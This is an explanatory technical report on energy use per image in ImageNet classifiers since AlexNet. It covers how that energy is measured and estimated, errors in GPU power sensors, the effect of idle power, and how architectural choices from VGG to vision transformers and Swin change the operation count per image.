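# Energy use per image in image-classification models since AlexNet

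## Image classifiers, ImageNet and the energy of one classification

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and outputs a label for what it shows, such as "strawberry" or "container ship". The electricity it uses per image depends on how much arithmetic it performs, how much data it moves, and which chip and software run it. Between 2012 and 2021, the accuracy of the best classifiers on a standard test rose from little more than half to nine tenths. Some newer models need hundreds of times more arithmetic per picture than the networks of 2012, while others need no more than those networks did and are still far more accurate. How much extra electricity the higher accuracy requires therefore depends a good deal on which models one compares.

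### What goes in, what comes out, and how ImageNet scores it

An image classifier receives a picture as a block of numbers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. Its output is 1,000 probabilities, one for each label it can give, and the label with the highest probability is its first guess. The network computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the products and passes the results on. Training adjusts the parameters over many labelled examples. After that they stay fixed, and each use of the network on a new picture is one inference.

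The 1,000 labels come from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted under the nouns of an electronic dictionary. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings. The builders found candidates through image search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each image matched its heading. When researchers quote a score "on ImageNet", they nearly always mean a smaller set used for an annual competition from 2010 to 2017. Since 2012 this set has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, which makes parts of the test harder than they sound.

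Each picture has one official label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where a program cannot determine from the picture which of the two to name. The competition therefore allowed five guesses per picture, and its main score, the top-5 error, was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 text, puts the winner's top-5 error at 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track.

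Top-1 accuracy is stricter. It is the share of test images for which the model's first guess matches the label, and on the 50,000 validation images one percentage point is 500 pictures. AlexNet's score is 56.5% in the compilation by Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, which means that it got about 28,260 of them right. (Some of the official labels are themselves wrong, which starts to matter near the top of the scale.)

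### The landmark models

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. It was new mostly in its scale. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and its makers trained it on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. A variant of it won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

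Networks grew deeper over the next few years. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, which stacks 3-by-3-pixel filters in networks of up to 19 layers. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, which runs filters of several sizes side by side and saves computation by using 1-by-1 filters to reduce the data that the larger filters process. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, whose shortcuts carry a signal past a few layers unchanged, which made networks of 152 layers trainable. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

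Other models were designed for efficiency. MobileNet, introduced in *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), split the usual convolution into two steps that together need less computation: a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, and a 1-by-1 convolution, which mixes the channels. *Batching for Green AI* (Yarally, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) reports that ShuffleNetV2 (2018) was designed for measured speed rather than a low operation count. EfficientNet (2019) enlarged a small network by scaling its depth, width and input resolution together in fixed proportions.

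The vision transformer (2020) replaced convolution with a design from language processing. It cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. Swin (2021) limited that exchange to small windows and shifted the windows between layers so that information still spreads across the image. ConvNeXt (2022) returned to pure convolution, with design choices gathered from the preceding decade. Most of these names refer to a family of models of different sizes (ResNet-50 has 50 layers, ResNet-152 has 152), and two models in the same family can differ severalfold in computation per image.

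The competition results are a poor guide to the accuracy of a single pass through any of these networks. To label a picture, Krizhevsky and colleagues ran their network on ten overlapping patches and mirror images and averaged the answers, which took ten times the electricity of one pass. GoogLeNet's entry used about 1,000 passes per picture, because Szegedy and colleagues combined seven networks and, according to Simonyan and Zisserman, used 144 crops. Published operation counts usually cover a single pass, so Desislavov and colleagues pair them only with single-crop accuracies. Pairing a ten-crop accuracy with a one-pass count would understate the computation behind that accuracy by a factor of ten.

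### Joules, watts and watt-hours

The joule (J) is a unit of energy. The watt (W) is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a human body uses energy at roughly 100 W. Energy per image is average power multiplied by time and divided by the number of images. A chip that draws 100 W and classifies 50 images a second therefore uses 2 J per image.

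Electricity meters and some benchmarks measure energy in watt-hours (Wh) instead of joules (J). One watt-hour is the energy delivered by one watt of power in an hour, or 3,600 J. A model that uses 1 Wh per 1,000 images therefore uses 3.6 J per image.

Energy per image leaves out training, which can take days or weeks on several GPUs. This report concentrates on inference because a developer trains a finished model once, while its users may run it millions of times a day. Simonyan and Zisserman trained each VGG network for 370,000 steps of 256 images, or about 95 million image presentations. Each presentation takes about three times as much arithmetic as a classification, because the error signal also has to travel back through the network. One training run therefore took roughly as much arithmetic as somewhat under 300 million classifications, which a service that labels ten million pictures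 a day would complete in a month. If a published model is hardly used, training it takes more energy than all its classifications.

Rough estimates for the industry are consistent with this. Desislavov and colleagues repeat a figure from a 2020 online talk on cloud computing that inference accounts for "up to 90%" of costs. Yarally and colleagues cite a Facebook AI study that attributes at least half of machine learning's operational carbon emissions to inference. Both figures cover machine learning as a whole, not just image classifiers.

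### Counting operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-adds, which multiply an input by a parameter and add the product to a running total. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it performs 363 multiply-adds at each position. Chip makers would count each multiply-add as two operations, for a total of 726, but many computer vision papers would count it as one.

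Published FLOP counts differ in whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two. Kaiming He and colleagues count it as one, giving 3.8 billion FLOPs for ResNet-50 and 7.6 billion for ResNet-101. Desislavov and colleagues count it as two, giving 7.6 billion for ResNet-50. A figure of 7.6 billion FLOPs can therefore refer to either network, although ResNet-101 does twice the work. Chip makers' speed figures count a multiply-add as two, so dividing a count of multiply-adds by one of them gives half the right running time, and therefore half the right energy. From here on, a multiply-add counts as two FLOPs, and figures from papers that count it as one are doubled. GoogLeNet's design budget of 1.5 billion multiply-adds, for example, becomes 3 billion FLOPs.

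### One division

A chip's efficiency is its speed divided by its power. Speed is in FLOPs per second and power is in joules per second, so the seconds cancel and what remains is FLOPs per joule. That gives the relation on which nearly every estimate in this field rests:

energy per image = operations per image ÷ operations per joule actually achieved

Suppose a model needs 10 billion FLOPs per image, and the chip has a peak speed of 10 trillion FLOPs per second at 200 W. At its peak, the chip performs 50 billion FLOPs per joule, so classifying one image takes 0.2 J. Chips rarely run at their peak. If this one runs at a fifth of its peak speed (20% utilisation) and still draws 200 W, it performs only 10 billion FLOPs per joule, and each image takes 1 J, five times as much. Classifying a thousand images then uses about 0.28 Wh.

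The relation is true by definition, since "operations per joule achieved" means the operations performed divided by the energy used. It is useful because it separates the model designer's contribution from that of the people who build chips and write the software for them. The separation is imperfect because a network's design also affects how busy it keeps the chip, and arithmetic units that are waiting for data from memory still draw some power. Halving a model's operations may therefore save much less than half of its energy.

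### Four questions about the trend

"Has image classification become more energy-hungry since 2012?" is really several questions, and their answers can point in opposite directions.

For the most accurate model of each year, the estimated energy per image rose exponentially, because chips did not improve nearly fast enough to offset the models' growth. Desislavov and colleagues count 1.42 billion FLOPs for a pass through AlexNet and 1,040 billion for a pass through EfficientNet-L2, a very large EfficientNet that reached 90.2% top-1 accuracy in 2021.

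The same study also fitted a line through all the classifiers in its collection to show the trend for the typical model of each year, and energy per image in joules stayed almost flat. These models are typical only in a loose sense. The study chose them for their citations and accuracy and did not weight them by how often people run each one, which matters for electricity demand.

Alternatively, one can fix the accuracy, at 75% for instance, and find the least energy per image needed to reach it each year. That minimum cannot rise as long as old models and chips remain available, so the only question is how fast it falls.

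Finally, one can run a single model, such as ResNet-50, on each new generation of chips. The operations per image stay constant, so any change in energy per image comes from the hardware and its software. This comparison does not show whether people have used the savings to run bigger models.

Studies of energy per image can seem to conflict when they measure different things. Yarally and colleagues measured five networks, each considered state of the art when it came out, and found that energy per image rose by 131% from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, while accuracy rose by 35% relative to AlexNet's. They ran every network on the same GPU, a GeForce GTX 1080, so their comparison excludes a decade of progress in chips. Desislavov and colleagues concluded that models in general use can keep improving at "almost constant energy consumption". They paired each model with the chips of its own year and included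 many models that never held a record. They also estimated energy largely from chips' rated power and speed, whereas Yarally and colleagues read the power draw from the GPU itself as it worked.

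## How energy per image is measured and estimated

Researchers obtain energy per image in two ways. Some run the model and record the power that the chip draws. Others estimate the energy without running the model, by dividing its operation count by the chip's efficiency, which they calculate from the manufacturer's figures. Estimating takes little work and is possible even for chips that are hard to find today, but Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, compared the two methods and found the estimates about three times too low on average.

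### Measuring one model step by step

Most studies read the power from a sensor on the graphics card. The current that feeds the card flows through a resistor of a few thousandths of an ohm, and the voltage across it shows how much current is flowing. Multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power, which Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, displays in watts.

Before recording anything, the researcher warms the card up. Yarally and colleagues noticed that their card drew more power than usual while idling in the first few minutes, which distorted some of their averages. They therefore passed 256 batches of 32 images through the network before each run. (A batch is a group of images that the card processes together, and the batch size is the number of images in it.)

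The model runs many times in a row because a single pass may produce only one new power reading or none. A fast GPU can finish a batch in less than a tenth of a second, and the power sensor on most cards of the past decade updates only every 20 or 100 milliseconds.

During the run, a program logs the reading at regular intervals. Yarally and colleagues logged it every 10 milliseconds, which is more often than the sensor updates. On an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, logging at that rate would record each reading about ten times. The repeats do no harm, but they make the log look more detailed than it is.

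The researcher calculates energy by multiplying each power reading by the length of its interval and adding up the products. This equals the average power multiplied by the running time. A card that averages 300 W for 10 seconds uses 3,000 J, and if it classifies 20,000 images in that time, each image takes 0.15 J. As a check, images per second times joules per image must equal the average power in watts (here 2,000 × 0.15 = 300). If the product is higher than the card's power limit, the result is wrong.

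Newer Nvidia cards also have a counter that tracks total energy used, in millijoules. Subtracting the reading before a run from the reading after it gives the energy used during the run. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter as its main measure because the available power readings were one-second averages, which hid shorter changes in power.

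### Errors in Nvidia's built-in sensor

*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023), by the Oxford group that compared estimates with measurements in 2024, tested the power sensors in more than 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations. When the researchers had physical access to a card, they put a separate meter between it and the power supply and took 5,000 readings a second. They then ran a program that switched the card between high and low power at regular intervals, and compared the meter's readings with those from nvidia-smi.

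Nvidia's documentation at the time gave an accuracy of ±5 W, but the tests showed an error that grows with power. The error was mostly within ±5%, which is ±35 W on a card drawing 700 W. The likely cause is the resistor, whose true resistance varies slightly between cards, even of the same model. Nvidia may have changed its documentation since then, as *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites it for a figure of 5%.

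A single card's sensor error is almost perfectly consistent, so it is safe to compare networks run on the same card. Comparisons between cards are less safe, because if one card's sensor reads 5% high and another's reads 5% low, the same consumption will appear to differ by about 10%.

The timing errors can be much larger. On the A100 and its successor, the H100, the sensor averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. On cards of the GTX 1080's generation, it covers 10 of every 20. If a program alternates between heavy and light work, the measured periods may fall mostly on one or the other. In one short test that repeated the same calculation four times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 W to 200 W. Many other recent cards report an average over the previous second by default, so readings from a short run partly reflect what the card was doing before the run began.

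To see what this does to energy figures, Yang and colleagues measured nine real programs, including the image classifier ResNet-50. When they ran each program once and took the readings at face value, the energy was wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They then followed a stricter procedure:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least 5 seconds. On cards whose sensor covers only part of the time, insert eight short pauses, so that the sensor catches different parts of the work.
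2. Do this four times, with a random delay between trials.
3. Discard the readings from the start of each trial, while the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest to allow for the sensor's delay.

This cut the average error to about 5%. What remained was the resistor's error, which only a comparison with an external meter can remove.

When an image classifier processes one full batch after another, the GPU draws fairly steady power, so a sensor that measures power only a quarter of the time should still give about the right average. The risk of error is greater when images arrive slowly and the GPU works in bursts, as it did in Yarally and colleagues' experiment, although much of the error should average out over a long run with many bursts.

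### What the measurement includes

*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), citing Nvidia's documentation, notes that the sensor covers the whole graphics card, including its memory. The sensor does not cover the rest of the server. A reading can also include more than its label suggests. On Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU and a general-purpose processor (CPU) in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the reading for "instant" GPU power also included the CPU.

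*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by a server running a language model. The server had two recent Nvidia GPUs and sensors for its other parts. The GPUs' own readings missed 41–45% of the server's energy. In one test, the server drew 1,406 W on average. The GPUs used 785 W, the two CPUs 333 W and the main memory 14 W. The remaining 274 W went to fans, power conversion and smaller components.

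On such a server, the 0.15 J per image in the example above would become roughly 0.26 J. The share could differ for an image classifier, whose CPU also decompresses and resizes the photographs. Fans also complicate the comparison, because a gaming card such as the GTX 1080 powers its own fans and its power reading includes them, whereas data-centre cards like the A100 rely on fans elsewhere in the server. Luo and colleagues put the fans in their server at about 133 W.

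Cooling the building and distributing the power use more energy. Data centres measure this overhead by dividing the building's total electricity use by that of its computers. If the ratio is 1.2, the 0.26 J becomes 0.31 J, about twice the card's sensor reading.

The three main studies of image classifiers cover only the energy used by the accelerator card. Their figures in joules therefore understate the energy a service uses and are not comparable with figures for whole servers.

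### How the three main studies work

*Trends in AI inference energy consumption* (2023), the revised journal version of a 2021 study by Desislavov and colleagues, estimates energy use from GPU specifications, without measuring power. The researchers collected the peak speed (the most operations per second the chip can perform in theory) and rated power (roughly what the card draws under sustained full load) of Nvidia GPUs launched from 2010 to 2021. They divided speed by power to get each GPU's efficiency and fitted a trend line to the results. They then divided each model's operation count by the trend line's value for the model's release date.

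AlexNet is therefore matched with chips from 2012. One of them, the GTX 680, has a listed efficiency of 15.85 billion FLOPs per joule, so AlexNet's 1.42 billion FLOPs would take 0.09 J on it. The estimate for a 2021 model also reflects nine more years of improvements in chip design.

Since late 2017, Nvidia has built tensor cores into its newer chips. These units multiply blocks of low-precision numbers quickly, but their advertised speeds are far above what neural networks reach in practice, partly because they cannot perform every operation in a network. Desislavov and colleagues corrected for this by looking up how much faster real image models ran with tensor cores, then multiplying the chip's peak speed without them by that factor. This lowered the A100's estimated efficiency from 780 billion to 131 billion FLOPs per joule.

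Some of the operation counts are estimates too. The figure of 1,040 billion FLOPs for EfficientNet-L2 is scaled up from a smaller network, EfficientNet-B7, which needs 74 billion. EfficientNet-L2 is 1.71 times as deep and 2.15 times as wide, and its input has 1.33 times as many pixels along each side. Operations grow in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so the estimate is 74 × 1.71 × 2.15² × 1.33², or about 1,040.

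Yarally and colleagues imitated a small online service. Their program generated classification requests at a steady 16, 32, 64 or 128 images per second and queued them for a GTX 1080, a gaming card from 2016. The card either waited for a full batch of 16, 32, 64 or 128 images, or processed whatever was in the queue as soon as it was free. Five networks, four arrival rates and five batching rules gave 100 combinations. To compare old and new networks, they averaged over the batching rules.

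Yarally and colleagues counted the energy that the card used while it waited, because batching involves waiting for each batch to fill. Each run ended after a fixed number of images, so runs with slow arrivals lasted longer and included more waiting. They therefore compared batching rules only within the same arrival rate.

In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues measured 1,200 ImageNet models on A100 and H100 cards without a queue, running each model at its best batch size so the card always had work. They used random numbers instead of photographs as inputs, which excluded loading and decoding from the measurement. A network of fixed design performs the same operations on either kind of input. Random inputs may raise the power draw slightly, though, and *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* used them in its tests specifically to maximise it. Yang and Armour (2025) presented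 the work in *The Hidden Joules* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and called it the largest evaluation of its kind.

Its figures are best read as what a busy, well-tuned card can achieve, while Yarally and colleagues' figures are closer to what a lightly used card achieves.

### Why peak speed and rated power mislead

Yang and colleagues also tested the estimating method against their measurements of many models. The estimates were too low by a factor of slightly more than 3 (geometric mean), and by a factor of nearly 40 in the worst cases.

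Most of this error must come from assuming the peak speed, since few networks get near it. In data collected by Desislavov and colleagues, the small network EfficientNet-B0 classified 6,176 images per second on a V100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU before the A100. At 0.78 billion FLOPs per image, that is 4.8 trillion FLOPs per second. They assume a speed of 35.7 trillion for this card, after the correction for tensor cores, so the network used about 13% of it. The estimating method gives 0.0066 J per image. If the card was really drawing its rated 300 W, the true figure was 0.049 J, more than seven times as much.

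A version of ResNet-50 reached roughly 70% of the assumed speed on the same card, so the estimate would be nearly right for that network. The correction for tensor cores cannot fix the gap between assumed and actual speed, because it multiplies the ordinary peak speed by an average factor and is based on the assumption that networks reach that peak.

Using a graphics card's rated power instead tends to overestimate energy, because many networks draw less than that. The GTX 1080 is rated at 180 W. In Yarally and colleagues' tests, its power peaked at only 87 W when running AlexNet, even with 128 images per batch, but reached 186 W with the vision transformer. Assuming 180 W for both would be about right for the transformer but would roughly double the energy estimate for AlexNet.

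The two errors do not cancel, because power falls much less than speed when a chip is underused. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured this on six GPUs training language models. With a batch size of 128, the GPUs reached 28–44% of their peak speed on average. With a batch size of 1, they reached less than 1.3% but still drew about 60% as much power as at batch size 128. Each operation therefore took at least 13 times as much energy. The exact numbers will differ for image classifiers, but an underused chip wastes power in the same way whatever it is computing.

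The "GPU utilisation" percentage that monitoring tools display is little help in correcting the estimates, because it measures the share of time in which the GPU was running any program, however slowly. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, it was 40–55% on the Nvidia cards with a batch size of 1, when the chips were using about a hundredth of their arithmetic speed. On an AMD GPU, it was 100% throughout.

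If every estimate were too low by the same factor of 3, the growth rates would stay the same. But the factor varies widely between models, so the estimates cannot show which of two models uses less energy unless their estimates are very far apart. Desislavov and colleagues knew that energy per operation can vary with network design, but argued that this matters little for a trend over many years on a logarithmic scale. That seems right for the most accurate models, because their operation counts grew more than 700-fold. It is less convincing for the nearly flat trend across all models. If newer networks tend to use a smaller share of the hardware's peak speed, their actual energy use could have risen while the estimate stayed level.

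### How idle power hides differences between models

Idle power is the power that a card draws while it waits for work. Suppose a card draws P watts when idle, and f images arrive each second. In one second the card uses P joules just by being switched on, and it classifies f images, so each image's share is P/f joules. The model adds some energy of its own, e, which is what the card uses above idle to classify one image:

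energy per image = P/f + e

The term P/f is the same for every model. For example, on a card with an idle power of 64 W, a small model might need 0.05 J per image above idle and a large one 0.5 J.

| Images per second | Idle share (P/f) | Small model | Large model | Large ÷ small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4.0 J | 4.05 J | 4.50 J | 1.1 |
| 32 | 2.0 J | 2.05 J | 2.50 J | 1.2 |
| 64 | 1.0 J | 1.05 J | 1.50 J | 1.4 |
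| 128 | 0.5 J | 0.55 J | 1.00 J | 1.8 |

At 16 images per second, the tenfold difference between the models shrinks to 11%, so switching to the small model would save almost nothing. The operator could save a good deal by putting more work on the card or using fewer cards.

An idle power of 64 W is high but not unrealistic. Enskat and Wiesner give that figure for Nvidia's L4, which is rated at just 72 W. The GTX 1080 in Yarally and colleagues' experiment must idle below about 65 W, since that was its peak power when it ran AlexNet on one or two images at a time.

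ConvNeXt used 131% more energy per image than AlexNet, but both figures include the energy the card used while idle. If idling made up half of AlexNet's energy, for instance, ConvNeXt would need about 3.6 times as much energy above idle as AlexNet, rather than 2.3 times. The 131% figure is fair for a card that spends part of its time waiting, but it understates the difference between the networks themselves.

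When each model runs at its top speed, as in the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, f is that speed and the idle share differs between models. If the small model in the table can process 1,000 images per second and the large one 200, their idle shares are 0.064 J and 0.32 J. The totals are then about 0.11 J and 0.82 J, so the large model uses about seven times as much energy per image as the small one.

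Measuring the whole server reintroduces the problem, because most parts outside the GPU draw nearly constant power. In the server that Luo and colleagues tested, everything outside the two GPUs drew 523 W at one request per second and 573 W at sixteen. If a server like that classified 1,000 images per second, those parts would add more than 0.5 J per image, several times what the small model uses on the card.

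## Operations per image from AlexNet to ConvNeXt

A model's designer has direct control over how many operations each image takes. For the most accurate ImageNet model, that number rose from 1.42 billion FLOPs in 2012 to an estimated 5,270 billion in 2021, a factor of about 3,700. Over the same years, designers found ways to do the same job with much less arithmetic, and many newer models need about as much as AlexNet did. A few short formulas explain both developments. (A GFLOP, below, is one billion FLOPs.)

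### The cost of one convolution layer

A convolution layer takes in a stack of square grids of numbers, called channels, and produces another stack. Suppose it takes in M channels and produces N, and each filter covers K × K positions. To compute one output number, a filter multiplies K × K numbers from each of the M input channels by its parameters and adds up the products, which takes K² × M multiply-adds. The layer has N filters, and each one computes a number at every position of a D × D output grid. So:

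multiply-adds = K² × M × N × D²

The number of FLOPs is twice the number of multiply-adds. Howard and colleagues give the example of a layer from the middle of a network, with 3-by-3 filters, 512 input channels, 512 output channels and a 14-by-14 grid. It needs 9 × 512 × 512 × 196, or about 462 million, multiply-adds, which is 0.92 GFLOPs. This is about two thirds of the arithmetic that all of AlexNet needs.

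Doubling the number of layers in a network doubles its operations. Doubling its width (the number of channels in every layer) quadruples them, because M and N both double. Doubling the side lengths of the input image also quadruples them, because every grid then has four times as many positions. Designers often make layers wider as the grids get smaller. In the networks of He and colleagues, the number of filters doubles whenever the sides of the grid halve, which keeps the number of operations per layer the same.

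The number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of operations. The layer in the example has 2.36 million parameters and uses each one 196 times per image, once at every grid position. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, uses each parameter only once, and most of AlexNet's 61 million parameters are in such layers. EfficientNet-B7 has only slightly more parameters, 66 million, but needs 74 GFLOPs per image, about 52 times as many as AlexNet.

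### Small filters and bottlenecks

VGG uses stacks of 3-by-3 filters in place of single larger filters. After two 3-by-3 layers, each output number depends on a 5-by-5 region of the input, and after three layers, on a 7-by-7 region. If every layer has C channels, three 3-by-3 layers take 27 × C² multiply-adds per position, 45% fewer than the 49 × C² that a single 7-by-7 layer takes.

The VGG networks still needed many operations per image, because their designers used small filters to build much deeper networks. *Edge Devices Inference Performance Comparison* (2023) describes this as their main contribution. VGG-16 takes 31 GFLOPs per image, 22 times as many as AlexNet. VGG-19 has three more layers, which add 8 GFLOPs and raise accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

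GoogLeNet, from the same year, needs only 3 GFLOPs and is 1.8 points less accurate than VGG-16. Much of the reduction in computation comes from 1-by-1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position without using neighbouring positions. A layer with 5-by-5 filters, 192 input channels and 32 output channels needs 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 multiply-adds per position. If a 1-by-1 layer first reduces the 192 channels to 16, that step takes 3,072 multiply-adds and the 5-by-5 filters take another 12,800, for a total of about a tenth of the original.

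ResNet's larger versions use the same technique in every block. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes this "bottleneck" as a 1-by-1 layer that reduces the number of channels, a 3-by-3 layer, and a 1-by-1 layer that restores the original number. In ResNet-50's first blocks, the channels go from 256 to 64 and back to 256, which takes 69,632 multiply-adds per position. Two ordinary 3-by-3 layers with 256 channels would take about 17 times as many.

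ResNet-34, which has no bottlenecks, takes 7.2 GFLOPs, 18% of VGG-19's count. ResNet-50 takes 7.6, although it has 16 more layers and passes four times as many channels from block to block. Even ResNet-152, at 22.6 GFLOPs, needs fewer operations than VGG-16, and its accuracy is more than five points higher. DenseNet reduced the count further. Its layers reuse earlier outputs, so each one needs to add only a few channels. DenseNet-201 takes 8.7 GFLOPs and is slightly more accurate than ResNet-152.

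### Splitting the convolution in two

An ordinary convolution does two jobs at once: it combines neighbouring positions and it combines channels. MobileNet does them one after the other. Its depthwise convolution, with one K-by-K filter per channel, takes K² × M × D² multiply-adds, and the 1-by-1 convolution that follows takes M × N × D². Dividing the sum of the two by the cost of an ordinary convolution gives

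(K² × M × D² + M × N × D²) ÷ (K² × M × N × D²) = 1/N + 1/K²

For the example layer, with 512 output channels and 3-by-3 filters, this ratio is 1/512 + 1/9, or about 0.113. The count falls from 462 million multiply-adds to 52.3 million, almost nine times fewer. With hundreds of output channels, the 1/N term is very small, so the count falls by a factor close to K², the number of positions that a filter covers.

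To measure how the split affects accuracy, Howard and colleagues also built MobileNet with ordinary convolutions. That version reached 71.7% accuracy with 9.7 GFLOPs, and the standard MobileNet reached 70.6% with 1.14. The split therefore reduced operations to about an eighth and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The energy saving is proportionally smaller, because depthwise convolutions run inefficiently on most chips.

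MobileNet's 1-by-1 layers, which mix the channels, account for 95% of its multiply-adds, and its depthwise layers account for 3%. Larger depthwise filters would therefore add little arithmetic, and ConvNeXt later used them for this reason.

Howard and colleagues also tested two ways of shrinking the network further. Removing a quarter of the channels from every layer cut the count to 0.65 GFLOPs and accuracy to 68.4%. Removing five layers instead gave a similar count, 0.61 GFLOPs, but a lower accuracy of 65.3%.

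*MobileNetV2* (2018) kept MobileNet's depthwise filters and inverted ResNet's bottleneck. ResNet narrows the data before filtering it because ordinary 3-by-3 filters need many operations. Depthwise filters need far fewer, so MobileNetV2 widens the data, filters it and then narrows it again. This "inverted bottleneck" network takes 0.6 GFLOPs, about half as many as MobileNet, and reaches 72.0% accuracy.

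### Scaling depth, width and resolution together

Adding layers, adding channels or using larger input images can make a good small network more accurate. *EfficientNet* (2019) showed that adding channels alone soon stops helping, and that it helps more, for the same number of operations, if the network also has more layers and receives larger images. *EfficientNet* therefore scaled all three together, multiplying the number of layers by 1.2, the number of channels by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15 at each step.

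If depth grows by a factor d, width by w and resolution by r, the layer formula implies that operations grow by

d × w² × r²

One EfficientNet scaling step therefore multiplies the operation count by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or 1.92, where the three factors are for depth (d), width (w) and resolution (r). Desislavov and colleagues print the relation as a sum, d + w² + r², but use the product in their calculations. EfficientNet's published figures show that the product is right. EfficientNet-B7 is 3.1 times as deep and twice as wide as EfficientNet-B0, and its input is 600 pixels wide instead of 224. The product is 3.1 × 2² × (600/224)², or about 89. Multiplied by B0's 0.78 GFLOPs, that predicts 69 GFLOPs, close to the published 74. The sum would rise only from 3 for B0 to 14.3 for B7, which predicts less than 4 GFLOPs.

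Resolution contributes the largest of the three factors, 7.2, so much of the computation in a large EfficientNet comes from processing larger images. A variant of B0 with the same network size but images 320 pixels wide takes about 1.6 GFLOPs instead of 0.78 and reaches 79.3% accuracy instead of 77.1%.

### Where a vision transformer's operations go

The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), has a different breakdown of operations. The standard medium-sized version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. It adds one more list, which collects information for the final label. The 197 lists pass through 12 blocks with the same structure.

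Some of the layers in each block process every list separately. If n is the number of lists and C is their length, these patch-wise layers cost the following:

- Four C-by-C tables of parameters prepare the lists for attention and process the result, which takes 4 × C² multiply-adds per list.
- A small two-layer network then expands each list to four times its length and shrinks it back, which takes another 8 × C².

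The total for all lists is 12 × n × C².

Attention is the step that lets patches exchange information. The model compares every list with every other, which takes n² comparisons of C multiply-adds each. It then gives each patch a weighted average of all the lists, which takes another n² × C. The total for a block is therefore

multiply-adds = 12 × n × C² + 2 × n² × C

Each block of ViT-B/16 uses 1,394 million multiply-adds for operations applied to each patch separately and 60 million for attention. The twelve blocks and the step that turns pixels into vectors total 17.6 billion multiply-adds, or 35.1 GFLOPs. *Elastic ViTs from Pretrained Models without Retraining* (2025) gives the same figure.

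Attention has a reputation for being expensive because its cost grows with the square of the number of patches. At 224 pixels, however, it makes up only 4% of the operations. Its cost relative to the patch-wise part is n ÷ 6C, which is small as long as the number of patches is well below six times the length of the lists. Doubling the sides of the image quadruples the patch-wise part but multiplies attention by 16. The formula gives these figures for ViT-B/16:

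| Image side (pixels) | Patches | Patch-wise GFLOPs | Attention GFLOPs | Attention share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 224 | 196 | 34 | 1.4 | 4% |
| 384 | 576 | 99 | 12 | 11% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 175 | 39 | 18% |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 701 | 619 | 47% |

In ordinary ImageNet classification, a vision transformer needs many operations mainly because it is wide and deep. Attention adds substantially to the count in tasks that need large, detailed images, such as finding many small objects in a street scene.

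The formula also explains why parameter count is a better guide to operations per image for transformers than for convolutional networks. A transformer uses nearly every parameter once per patch, so its operation count is roughly 2 × parameters × patches. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between parameters and operations for transformers, compared with 0.772 for convolutional networks.

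### What Swin's windows change

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) designed the model in *Swin Transformer* to work with much smaller patches. Its patches are 4 by 4 pixels, so a 224-pixel image has 3,136 of them instead of 196. In the first blocks of the smallest Swin, each patch is represented by 96 numbers. The patch-wise layers in each of these blocks take 347 million multiply-adds, but attention among all the patches would take 1,888 million, more than five times as many.

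Swin therefore divides the image into windows of 7 by 7 patches, and each patch exchanges information only with the 49 patches in its own window. This changes the attention term from 2 × n² × C to 2 × 49 × n × C, which is 64 times smaller in the first blocks, at 30 million multiply-adds. The smallest Swin takes 9 GFLOPs, and attention across the whole image would add more than 7 GFLOPs in its first two blocks alone. Because the window size is fixed, the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

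Swin's windows shift by half their width in every other block so that information can cross their borders. Without the shift, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.2%.

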